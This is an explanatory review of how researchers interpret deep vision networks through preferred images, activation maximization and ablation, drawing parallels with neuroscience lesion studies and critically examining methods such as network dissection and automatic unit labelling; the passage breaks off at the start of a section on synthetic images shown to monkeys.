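# Preferred Images and Lesions in Deep Vision Networks: Do They Explain How the Networks Work?

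## What the methods borrow from neuroscience and what a faithful explanation must show

A deep vision network is a computer program that takes in an image and produces an output, most often the name of the main object in the picture. Engineers choose the network's structure, but they do not write the rules it uses to tell a dog from a cat. Instead, a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until most of its answers are right. Researchers can read these numbers, but the numbers alone do not show how the network arrives at an answer. To find out, researchers have borrowed two methods from neuroscience. They look for the images that activate one part of the network most strongly, and they remove parts to see what the network can no longer do. The results are often striking, but it is easy to conclude more from them than they support.

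### Inside a convolutional network

Many of the founding experiments, in the 2010s, used convolutional networks that sort images into categories. These networks are made of layers of units. As Storrs and Kriegeskorte explain in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019), a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation. A common function replaces negative sums with zero. With this function and weights of 2 and −1, inputs of 3 and 4 give a sum of 2 and an activation of 2, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and an activation of 0.

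In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small grid called a filter, which the network applies at every position in the image. Lindsay's *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) describes the result as a feature map, a grid with one activation for each position. Here, "unit" means a filter together with its feature map, and researchers often average the map to get a single activation per image. A pooling step then keeps only the largest activation in each small neighborhood, so the exact position of a pattern matters less. After several rounds of filtering and pooling, units draw on large patches of the image and respond to complex patterns. The last layer has one unit for each category. That unit's activation is the class score, and the network chooses the category with the highest score.

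Training starts from small random weights. An algorithm compares the network's scores with the correct labels for a large set of images and shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers then measure accuracy, the share of correct answers, on a separate test set of images not used in training. Much of the early work used ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories. In 2012, an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed earlier systems on ImageNet. AlexNet has 60 million adjustable numbers, and Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, cite that size as one reason why researchers with full access to a network still do not understand it.

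### Preferred stimuli in brains and networks

Neuroscientists have long characterized a neuron by its preferred stimulus, the one that draws the strongest response. In the best-known case, in 1958, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats spots of light and dark, the accepted stimulus of the time, while recording from single cells in the visual cortex. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the cells stayed silent until, hours into one recording, the two men slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell fired in a burst. The dot itself was not the cause, because these cells prefer edges and bars at a particular angle, as Hubel and Wiesel reported in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). The episode also shows a weakness of the method, since experimenters can find a preference only among the stimuli they try.

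Hubel and Wiesel distinguished simple cells, which respond to a bar at one location and orientation, from complex cells, which also prefer one orientation but tolerate small shifts in position. They proposed that a complex cell collects the outputs of several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned the proposal into a working model, the Neocognitron, from which today's convolutional networks descend. In these networks, filters act like simple cells and pooling acts like complex cells. Lindsay argues that because engineers built in these similarities, only matches that nobody designed can support the idea that a network computes as the visual system does. One such match is that, after training, the first-layer filters resemble striped edge patterns.

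*Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque* (Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender, 1972) extended the search for preferred stimuli to a region much later in the visual pathway. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite the paper among the origins of the "face cell". In *Hippocampal Discoveries*, Rolls, who later recorded from the same region in awake monkeys, describes these early cells as responding to stimuli such as hands. On either account, the cells preferred objects rather than the edges that Hubel and Wiesel had found.

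Researchers can do the same search in a network in two ways. They can run a large dataset through the network and collect the images that activate a unit most strongly, called its top-activating images. Or they can start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step to activate the unit as strongly as possible. This procedure is called activation maximization, and the synthetic image it produces is a feature visualization. According to Barrett and colleagues, early units typically respond most strongly to edges, middle units to textures, and units in the last layer to object-like images. They add that the preferred images of units in the middle layers can't always be described in words.

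### Lesions and inactivation

Knowing a cell's preferred stimulus is not enough to determine whether the animal needs the cell. To find out, neuroscientists damage a region, or silence it for a few hours, and observe what the animal fails to do. They use both kinds of evidence to argue that inferotemporal cortex has a role in recognition. *Long-Term Stability of Visual Pattern Selective Responses of Monkey Temporal Lobe Neurons* summarizes evidence that removing one area of this cortex severely impairs visual recognition and that single neurons in it respond selectively to complex stimuli.

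Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, carried out a careful version of the test for faces. They trained two macaques to find a target among 24 objects on a touchscreen within three seconds. The target was a human face, a monkey's body or a shoe, faded to varying degrees into a cluttered background. They then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into face patch ML, one of twelve small regions of the temporal lobe where face-selective cells cluster. A tracer in the injection, visible on a brain scan, showed that the drug reached 44% of the patch on average. Over 11 sessions, face detection fell by about 11%, while detection of bodies and shoes did not fall significantly.

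The argument depends mostly on the controls. Performance returned to normal in later sessions, which points to the drug rather than a lasting injury. Ten injections beside the patch produced only a weak, non-significant drop, so the location mattered. A drowsy or distracted monkey would have missed shoes as well.

Even so, the result is only a single dissociation. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in a review of what neuroscience can offer research on artificial networks, explain why a double dissociation is stronger evidence. In a double dissociation, damage to region A impairs function X but spares Y, while damage to region B impairs Y but spares X. Sadagopan and colleagues did not silence a body patch to test for the second half of this pattern. They also did not track the monkeys' eyes. Azadi, Lopez and colleagues (2024) have since shown, in *Inactivation of face-selective neurons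 alters eye movements when free viewing faces*, that face-selective neurons help steer a monkey's gaze. Some of the lost performance might therefore come from looking in the wrong places, though neither experiment shows how much. The deficit also shrank by about one percentage point per session, perhaps because the animals learned to rely on the untouched hemisphere or on other cues.

Networks remove most of the practical obstacles. As Storrs and Kriegeskorte point out, a researcher can record every unit for millions of images without tiring or harming anything, and can silence and restore any combination of parts. Interpretation is still a problem, because the effects of a lesion can be misleading in any system whose other parts react to the damage.

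### Single neurons and populations

In their simplest form, both methods treat the single neuron as the unit to explain, and neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether it is the right unit. On the single-neuron account, a cell stands for something that people can name. The extreme case is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires when a person sees or thinks of her grandmother. The idea was mostly a joke, but He and colleagues mention a human neuron that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name.

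According to the population account, the information lies in the pattern of activity across many cells, most of which have no clear preference. Barrett and colleagues note that sharply tuned neurons are relatively uncommon and that neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry a good deal of information about the task. Hu and colleagues cite a case from the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters could still read out task variables from the population after excluding the selective neurons from the analysis.

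A made-up example with two units and four classes shows how such a code can work. The numbers are mean activations.

| | Dog | Cat | Car | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unit B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Neither unit is a dog detector. Unit A responds equally to dogs and cars, so it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds strongly to unrelated things. But a unit in the next layer that adds the responses of A and B, and stays at zero unless the sum exceeds 3, responds only to dogs. A weighted combination of units, such as A + B, is a direction in the layer, and a single unit is the special case where only one weight is nonzero. If a network stores "dog" in a direction that combines several units, a catalog of each unit's preferred images will not reveal it.

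### Ablation and the class selectivity index

Ablation, the network version of a lesion, fixes a unit's output so that it no longer carries information about the image. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) set out the procedure that many later studies follow. They held the unit's entire feature map at a constant value, ran the test images through the network again, and compared the accuracy or error with that of the intact network. They used zero as the constant because holding a unit at its average activation did more damage in their networks. Other researchers add noise or substitute the activation from a different image, and the measured effect of removing a unit depends partly on the method.

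To compare a unit's importance with its preferences, Morcos and colleagues needed a number for the preferences, and they adapted one from neuroscience. For each class they average the unit's activation over all test images of that class. With μ_max as the highest of these class means and μ_−max as the mean for all the other classes, the index is

$$\text{class selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

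A unit with a mean activation of 3 for its preferred class and 1 for the others scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the unit's average activation is the same for every class, and a score of 1 means that only one class activates it. The scale is nonlinear in the ratio of the two means, so a score of 0.9 corresponds to a response nineteen times as strong, compared with three times for 0.5. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* applies an index of the same form to face patch ML in two monkeys and reports averages of 0.63 and 0.64, which correspond to responses between four and five times as large for faces as for other images.

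The index leaves out much of the information about a unit's responses. Unit A in the table above has a mean of 2 for dogs and two thirds for the other classes together, so it also scores 0.5, although it responds as much to cars as to dogs. Morcos and colleagues also acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class scores low, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which also credits a unit for distinguishing among many classes, and obtained similar results. Whether selective units matter more to a network than others is disputed. Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to the damage caused by ablating it, whereas *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that single units matter for the accuracy of specific classes.

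Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for a behavior, meaning that the network cannot produce the behavior without it. A unit is sufficient, in a given setting, if changing its activation alone produces the behavior. To test for sufficiency, researchers can show the network a cat, swap in the activation the unit had for a dog, and see whether the answer changes to "dog". As He and colleagues stress, a successful swap does not show that the unit is necessary, because the network may have other ways to reach the same answer.

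Redundancy, where several units carry the same information, complicates the test for necessity. Suppose two units each add 3 to the score for "dog" in a picture of a dog, and the score for "cat" is 2. If a researcher removes only one of them at a time, "dog" still wins by 3 to 2, and the researcher will conclude that neither unit matters. Removing both makes the network answer "cat", which is wrong. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) names redundancy as one reason conclusions from single-unit ablation can mislead.

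### Four claims in one sentence

Studies of single units can lead people to say things like "this unit detects dogs, and the network uses it to recognize dogs". That sentence contains four claims, and each can be true even if the next is false.

| Claim | Methods that bear on it | How it can fail when the previous claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| The unit responds to dogs. | Top-activating images; feature visualization | |
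| Dogs account for its responses generally. | Activations over a whole image set, including weak ones; tests of whether people can predict the unit's activations | Dogs produce the highest activations, but carpets and lawns produce most of the others. |
| Removing the unit changes what the network does. | Ablation of single units and of groups | Other units carry the same information. |
| The unit performs the role claimed. | Interventions with predictions made in advance; analysis of the weights; tests on systems whose mechanism is known | The unit matters for dogs because it does something else. |

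The claim about responses in general is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a unit's nine top-activating images all show dogs, but only 500 of the 5,000 test images that activate it do. The next layer adds up weak activations as well as strong ones, so the unit's responses to the other 4,500 images also affect what the network computes. Class selectivity summarizes this wider range of responses coarsely, and only in terms of the dataset's classes. The same issue arises in neuroscience with face cells. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* describes recordings from macaques that viewed faces, ordinary objects and objects in which people see illusory faces. The conclusion in its title suggests that "face" is too simple a label for what drives these cells.

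A lesion effect alone does not establish a unit's role, because many different operations would produce the same effect. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy on dogs might respond to fur, leashes or lawns, or it might lower the score for "wolf". These possibilities lead to different predictions. If the unit responds to fur, removing it should also hurt the recognition of other furry animals, and editing the fur out of dog images should lower its activation. As He and colleagues warn, a component's role in one task or context also need not be its role in another.

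*Selectivity considered harmful* argues that ablation cannot establish whether units need to become selective in the first place, because researchers ablate a network only after training it. To test that, they have to change the training.

A faithful explanation must match the computation that the network performs on ordinary images, not just seem plausible to people. For the dog unit, this requires evidence for all four claims.

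### The principles of Hu and colleagues

Hu and colleagues reach similar distinctions by comparing the history of neuroscience with recent work on artificial networks. They report no new experiments and argue from the examples they collect. They first caution that researchers should ask how much a conclusion depends on the measuring instrument before drawing it. They note that feature visualizations can show compelling structure that is only weakly connected to the computation. They then give five principles.

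1. Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis. Someone who finds a selective unit should ask whether the population still supports the computation without it, and someone who finds a pattern in the population should ask whether a few units are enough to explain the behavior.
2. Separate the information that a system represents from the information that it uses. Researchers often train a simple classifier, a decoder, to read some property from a layer's activations, and success proves only that the information is present. In human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from broad stretches of the visual system, yet only some of those signals predict how people categorize.
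3. Separate causal relevance from causal role. An ablation that changes behavior establishes relevance. To establish a role, a researcher has to name the operation and derive what should follow: where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay as they were.
4. Separate the roles of the parts from their organization. When experimenters briefly silenced one side of a mouse's motor cortex during the planning of a movement, its activity soon recovered; when they silenced both sides, it did not recover by the end of the delay period. The two halves back each other up, a fact about their relation that no description of one half contains.
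5. Look for what stays constant across networks and conditions, and then return to the choice of object. Barrett and colleagues report a relevant case for image networks: after training from different random starting points, individual units differed between networks, while groups of units spanned overlapping sets of directions.

The second and third principles correspond closely to the claims about behavior and role, and the last two concern more than a single unit. None of the five specifically addresses the claim that dogs account for a unit's responses generally. This omission matters in vision research because so much of the evidence starts from the few images that activate a unit most. A lesion does not fill the gap, because it silences a unit's weak activations along with its strong ones, so a drop in accuracy does not show which of them the network was using.

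## Collecting the images that activate a unit most

To find a unit's top-activating images, a researcher ranks a large image set by the unit's activation. In a convolutional network, the feature map shows where in each image the activation peaked, so the researcher can crop the image to that region. Someone then looks at the crops and names what they have in common.

*Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, lists several problems with this procedure. The image set may lack the stimuli that matter most, as in Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. If a top-activating image shows a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch caused the activation. Researchers also commonly look at only nine images per unit, and all nine may show the same kind of thing even though the unit responds to others. The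 survey mentions a unit in a version of AlexNet that responds to both human and lion faces.

### Object detectors in a network trained on scenes

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used this procedure systematically to compare two networks with the same AlexNet structure. One had learned to sort ImageNet's photographs into object categories, and the other to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or art gallery. The second network's training labels named only the scene, not the objects in it, such as a bed or a painting.

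For each unit, they ranked about 200,000 images by activation. To find the part of each top image that mattered, they covered one 11-by-11-pixel patch at a time, at about 5,000 positions, and measured how much the activation changed. A large change marked a region that the unit depended on. These regions were much smaller than the network's structure allows. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, a unit can draw on a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected its activation was about 72 pixels wide on average. Cropping to this region often shows whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, though not when both fit inside the crop.

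Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at the 60 top crops for each unit. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the crops that did not fit it, and said whether the theme was a color, a texture, a surface, an object part, an object or a scene. Zhou and colleagues added three images that did not belong, to catch careless answers. A unit's precision is the share of its crops that fit the theme. In their examples, precision was 96% for a unit labeled "legs", 84% for "lamps", 70% for "pool table" and 60% for "dinner table". Zhou and colleagues kept only the units with precision above 75%, about 60% of each layer.

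In both networks, early units mostly responded to colors and simple elements, and later units more often responded to objects and scenes. Surprisingly, the scene network had more object detectors in its last convolutional layer than the network trained on objects. Zhou and colleagues counted 151 among the scene network's 256 units, compared with 59 of 256 in the object network. They explain that scenes are made of objects, so a network that has to recognize bedrooms benefits from recognizing beds.

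The researchers also had some evidence that the scene network relied on objects. They used images in which people had outlined every object, and removed the outlined regions one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowered the score for the correct class least, until the network gave a wrong answer. Beds remained in 87% of the bedroom images and windows in 21%. This shows that beds matter to the network's answer, but not which units carry the information.

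A unit can have high precision without being a detector in the everyday sense. The workers judged 60 crops from about 200,000 images (0.03%), and precision measures only how uniform those crops are. A unit labeled "lamps" could not respond to most lamps and still have the same precision.

### Network dissection

Network dissection replaces the human labelers with a calculation for each unit, and it counts some of what precision leaves out. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

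1. Run a set of images that the network did not see in training, and record the unit's activation at every position in every image.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 1% of these activations exceed. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active region.
3. Use a second network, trained to outline things in images, to mark which positions show each of 1,825 concepts. The concepts include objects, parts of objects, materials and colors.
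4. For each concept, measure how well the marked positions match the unit's active region.
5. Label the unit with the concept that matches best.

The measure in the fourth step is intersection over union, or IoU. It divides the positions that belong to both regions by the positions that belong to at least one of them:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{positions in both the active region and the concept}}{\text{positions in either or both}}$$

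Suppose that, in a set of 10,000 positions, the unit is active on 100, the concept covers 400, and the two overlap on 50. The union is 100 + 400 − 50 = 450 positions, so the IoU is 50/450, or 0.11. The precision is 50%, because half of the active region shows the concept. The recall, meaning the share of the concept that the unit covers, is 50/400, or 12.5%. A person who looked only at the active region would not know about the 350 positions that the unit missed.

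The fixed 1% threshold also limits the score. Even if the unit's active region lay entirely within the concept, the IoU in this example could not exceed 100/400, or 0.25. The threshold also limits scores for rare concepts. If airplanes cover 0.2% of positions, a unit that responds most strongly to every one of those positions is still active on 1% of all positions, so its IoU cannot exceed 0.2. A low IoU is therefore partly a result of the method, and scores for concepts of different sizes are hard to compare.

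Bau and colleagues dissected all 512 units in the last convolutional layer and ignored matches with an IoU below 4%. The remaining units matched 51 classes of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colors, and several units often matched the same concept. Their best-known example is unit 150, which matched "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. The training labels included "runway" and "hangar" but not "airplane", and pictures of runways do not always contain airplanes.

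Suppose a concept covers 1% of positions, the same share as a unit's active region. At the IoU cutoff of 4%, the two would overlap on only about 0.08% of positions, so about 92% of the active region would lie outside the concept the unit is named after. On the same assumption, about one in six of unit 150's active positions would fall on an airplane. These scores are still well above chance. If the unit and the concept were unrelated, the expected IoU would be about 0.5%, roughly an eighth of the cutoff. The labels reflect real associations, but much weaker ones than the word "detector" suggests.

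Some of the mismatch may also come from errors by the network that outlines the concepts. Its outlines of objects have a mean IoU of only 23.4% with human ones. If it misses an airplane that unit 150 responds to, the method counts the unit's correct response as an error.

### Misses and false alarms

Bau and colleagues also tested unit 150 without outlines, using whole images from ImageNet, which has two airplane classes ("airliner" and "warplane"). They called an image an airplane whenever the unit's peak activation exceeded a fixed value. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplane images accepted and the share of other images rejected, so guessing would score 50%. The result is good evidence that the unit's response to airplanes carries over to a new set of photographs.

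An image that passes the test may still be unlikely to show an airplane, because airplanes make up only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In a set of 50,000 images split evenly among the classes, 100 show airplanes. If the test is equally accurate on airplanes and other images, about 86 airplanes and about 7,200 other images pass, so only about 1 in 85 of the images that pass shows an airplane. If no other images pass, the same balanced accuracy means that the test misses 29% of the airplanes. Balanced accuracy alone does not distinguish these two very different units.

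Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures of selectivity on the same units in AlexNet. The measures disagreed, and the researchers attribute some of the field's conflicting conclusions to the choice of measure. They therefore also measured the share of images of an object that activated each unit and the share of other images that did. They reported that even the most selective units missed many images of their object, responded to many images of other things, or both. An earlier conference paper by the same group, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, makes the same complaint.

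Gale and colleagues disagree with Bau and colleagues partly because they define "detector" differently. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its high activations coincide with one concept more than with any other, and many units pass that test. Gale and colleagues require a detector to tell the object apart from everything else. This is closer to what most people would mean by the word, and to what a unit would have to do if the rest of the network relied on it alone. But the information that identifies the object may lie in a combination of units, so poor scores for single units do not show that the network lacks it.

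Bau and colleagues found misses themselves when they dissected a generator, a network that produces images instead of classifying them. One unit was highly active where windows appeared in generated kitchens, and a threshold on that unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a kitchen would contain a large window. But the generator often produced large windows while the unit stayed below the threshold. They suggest that other units could produce those windows. They then removed units from both the generator and their classifier, which provides a different kind of evidence from matching units with concepts.

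### Units that respond to what is missing

The images that activate a unit most contain several features that together raise its activation and nothing that lowers it. They therefore don't show what lowers the activation, even though some of a unit's weights can be negative.

In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied units that encode the absence of a concept, which they define as units whose activation falls when the concept is added to an image. Such a unit needs only a negative weight from a unit that responds to the concept, and some other input that keeps its activation up when the concept is missing. They illustrate this with a tiny network that they trained to decide whether an image contains a green pixel. One output learned to respond when there was no green pixel by adding up the red and blue pixels and subtracting the green one. Its top-activating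 patches show red and blue pixels, and nobody who looked at them would guess that the output is about green. The patches that activate it least show the green pixel.

They then looked for the same effect in three networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took its 100 top-activating images and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a corner. The patch was either random or one of the patches that activated the unit least. Two of the networks are convolutional. The third, ViT-B/16, is a vision transformer, a design that cuts an image into small squares and repeatedly mixes information among them. Hesse and colleagues report these mean activations, along with the number of units for which the two kinds of patch had significantly different effects:

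| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Units affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 512 of 512 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 2,036 of 2,048 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | 615 of 768 |

The scales differ between networks, so the values are compared within each row. In the convolutional networks, a small patch in the corner removed most of a unit's activation to its preferred images, while a random patch removed little. The effect was weaker in the vision transformer. In ResNet-50, it was stronger in the first and last blocks than in those between.

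The number of affected units is less remarkable than it looks, because the definition requires only that some pattern lower the activation, and most units with negative weights will meet it. The pattern need not be a concept that people can name. In the illustrations by Hesse and colleagues, units that respond to one kind of dog or other animal seem to be suppressed by its close relatives. For instance, a unit that matters for recognizing Border Collies responds less when the image contains features of a Leonberger. But they picked three patches by hand from the eight least-activating ones for each illustration, and the full sets show several unrelated things, so the patches that activate a unit least can be as mixed as those that activate it most.

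The suppression does affect the network's answers, though the size of the measured effect depends on the method. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the unit that contributed most to the answer and pasted its eight least-activating patches along the border. The answer changed in 84% of cases, against 8% for random patches. However, a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they allowed the patches only to lower activations, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, more than double the 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore accounts for a small part of the 84%.

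Network dissection does not identify the concepts that suppress a unit. An extension of it can give a unit a label such as "water but not blue", based on where the unit's active region does and does not overlap with each concept. Hesse and colleagues pasted patches of the concepts that followed "not" in such labels into images, and the unit's activation fell no further than with random patches. The concepts did not suppress the units, even though they did not appear where the units were active in the image set.

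### Automatic labels and the removal test

Network dissection can find a concept only if it is on a preset list and a second network can outline it. Newer methods don't need the outlines. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to find the words that best fit a unit's top-activating images. By default it chooses from the 20,000 most common English words, so it still needs a list, though a much longer one.

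*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed list. It starts with a few ImageNet class names and their scores. From these, a language model proposes a new concept, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation for those pictures becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final attempt to summarize the best concepts, the highest-scoring concept becomes the unit's label. For one unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the best class names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46 and became the label. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search then kept proposing concepts related to weights and neglected whatever the pool table had in common with the unit's other preferences. On average, 25% of the winning labels were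 concepts the language model had proposed that were not on the starting list.

How good the labels are depends heavily on the test. The first test measures how often a generated picture of the labeled concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen ordinary photograph does. Across six networks, this happened in 95% of comparisons for LINE's labels and 84% for CLIP-Dissect's. The gap was wider on the two transformers in the group, a vision transformer and DINOv3, which was trained without human labels. LINE scored 94% on both, while CLIP-Dissect scored 74% and 76%.

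The second test uses a large set of ordinary photographs that covers the unit's full range of activations. A separate model rates how well each photograph fits the label, and the researchers correlate these ratings with the unit's actual activations. A perfect label would approach a correlation of 1. Zaigrajew and colleagues report an overall average of 0.047 for LINE and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE's best average for any network was 0.081, and its averages for the two transformers were 0.026 and 0.032. LINE's correlations are higher than CLIP-Dissect's but too small to support the researchers' suggestion that its labels fit the full range of activations, since a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a quarter of one percent of the variation in a unit's activation.

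Part of the shortfall may come from the model that rates the photographs, and a label for something rare can't correlate strongly with activations over images that mostly lack it. But two other results in the paper suggest that the search itself favors the extreme end of a unit's activations. For both transformers, the best class name from the starting list gave a slightly higher correlation than the full search did, even though the search found concepts that activated the units more. For one of the convolutional networks, joining the top three concepts into one label raised the correlation from 0.057 to 0.097, as one would expect if a unit responds to several things and each concept names only one of them.

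Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked some labels by asking an image-editing model to remove the labeled object from photographs that strongly activated the unit and leave the rest of the scene alone. When the editor removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the activations of the units with those labels dropped almost to zero. This is better evidence than a row of similar pictures, because a unit that responded to the railway tracks would have stayed active after the train was removed.

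The test depends on how well the images are edited. In some photographs the editor left part of the object in place or changed something unrelated, and in one case the activation rose. Some edited images also had a different resolution from the originals, which may itself lower activations. Removing a different object from the same photograph would help separate the effect of the label from that of the editing.

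Even with perfect editing, the test would show only what activates the unit. Researchers change the image and measure the unit's response, which doesn't show how later layers use that response. To find out, they have to change the unit itself and measure the network's output.

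## Synthesizing images that maximize a unit's activation

A search for top-activating images can only find images already in the set, whereas activation maximization builds an image from scratch. It can also avoid the problem of the bird and the branch, because if only the bird raises a unit's activation, adding a branch does not help to maximize it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that a main reason to synthesize images is that optimization separates what causes an activation from what merely appears alongside the cause.

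### The optimization problem

Write a(x) for the unit's activation when the network receives the image x. The goal is to find the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x)$$

Nobody can try every possible image, so researchers climb toward the maximum in small steps. They start from random noise and compute the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how fast the activation would rise if that value increased. Then they move all the pixel values a little in the direction that raises the activation:

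$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$$

The number η sets the step size. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights. Here, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, the weights stay fixed and only the image changes.

Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights of 2 and −1. Its gradient is (2, −1) wherever its activation is positive. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.5, the activation is 0.5. One step with η = 0.1 changes the inputs to 0.7 and 0.4 and raises the activation to 1. Further steps would raise it without limit, so the problem needs a constraint. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method and rescaled the image after every step to keep the sum of its squared pixel values constant. Under this constraint, the best image for a first-layer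 unit is a scaled copy of its own filter. The best image for a unit in a later layer can't be found so directly, and gradient ascent can end at a local peak, an image that no small change improves although a better one exists.

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on small networks trained on handwritten digits, 28 pixels wide, or patches of photographs, 12 pixels wide. For each unit, they started the climb from nine different noise images. To their surprise, most of the climbs reached roughly the same pattern. They concluded that either they had been consistently lucky or the units in these networks had one dominant peak. They had proposed that such a pattern could be a good "first-order representation" of what a unit does, and based on these results they wrote that displaying the dominant peak characterizes the unit well.

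### Noise and its remedies

The plain procedure fails on images the size of ordinary photographs. Olah and colleagues report that it produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. The number of pixels is part of the problem. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. If a unit gave each value a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign would raise the unit's input by about 15, and a person would hardly see the change. Olah and colleagues also blame pooling and filters that skip positions, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they say they do not fully understand the effect.

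Researchers therefore require the image to look natural in some respect. One way is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[ a(x) - \lambda R(x) \right]$$

R(x) is large for images the researchers want to avoid, and λ sets the penalty's weight. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses total variation as the penalty, which adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Noise has a high total variation, but so do sharp edges and fine textures. If a unit responds to fine stripes, a penalty strong enough to remove the noise will also fade the stripes, and a viewer can't tell this from the finished image.

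Researchers can also randomly move, rotate and resize the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. This assumes that the unit tolerates small changes in position and size. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again, at each of 2,560 steps. They also adjusted the steps to match the way colors and neighboring pixels vary together in photographs. They could not tell whether this adjustment only speeds up the optimization or also changes which maximum it reaches.

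The most realistic pictures come from a generator, a network that has learned to turn a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Researchers adjust the code instead of the pixels, so the result is always an image the generator can produce. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) reports images that "look almost real". Olah and colleagues object that it may then be unclear which parts of an image came from the network under study and which came from the generator. If a unit responds only to a dog's ear, a generator trained on photographs may well add the rest of the dog, and the image then won't show which part the unit responds to, as with the bird and the branch.

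Even with these remedies, a single image shows only one peak in a unit's activation. To find others, Olah and colleagues synthesized several images for a unit at once, adding a diversity term that favors differences among them. For one unit, the images included cats, foxes and cars. This is useful evidence that the unit is polysemantic, which a single image could have hidden. But the diversity term can also make the images differ in unnatural ways or add irrelevant details, such as eyes.

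Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale from unconstrained optimization, which finds images that have little to do with the network's ordinary work, to photographs from the dataset, which are realistic but contain misleading correlations. Each remedy reduces one of these problems but introduces some of the other.

Researchers have based many of these choices on how the pictures look to people. Erhan and colleagues used few constraints in 2009. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) added several because earlier images were hard to recognize, and by 2017 Olah and colleagues could publish pictures for every unit of GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1). According to an undated essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization*, researchers adjust their procedures using their own judgment of the pictures as feedback. In *Don't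 trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues report that for one figure they stopped the optimization wherever the picture looked best, and they say that no principled rule exists for when to stop. A recognizable picture is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to something recognizable, because researchers may have tuned the procedure until it produced one.

### Synthetic images shown to monkeys

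In 2019, two groups showed synthetic images to macaques while recording from neurons in the visual cortex. They couldn't compute a gradient through the brain, because nobody knows all its connections and their strengths, so each group used a different method to synthesize its images.

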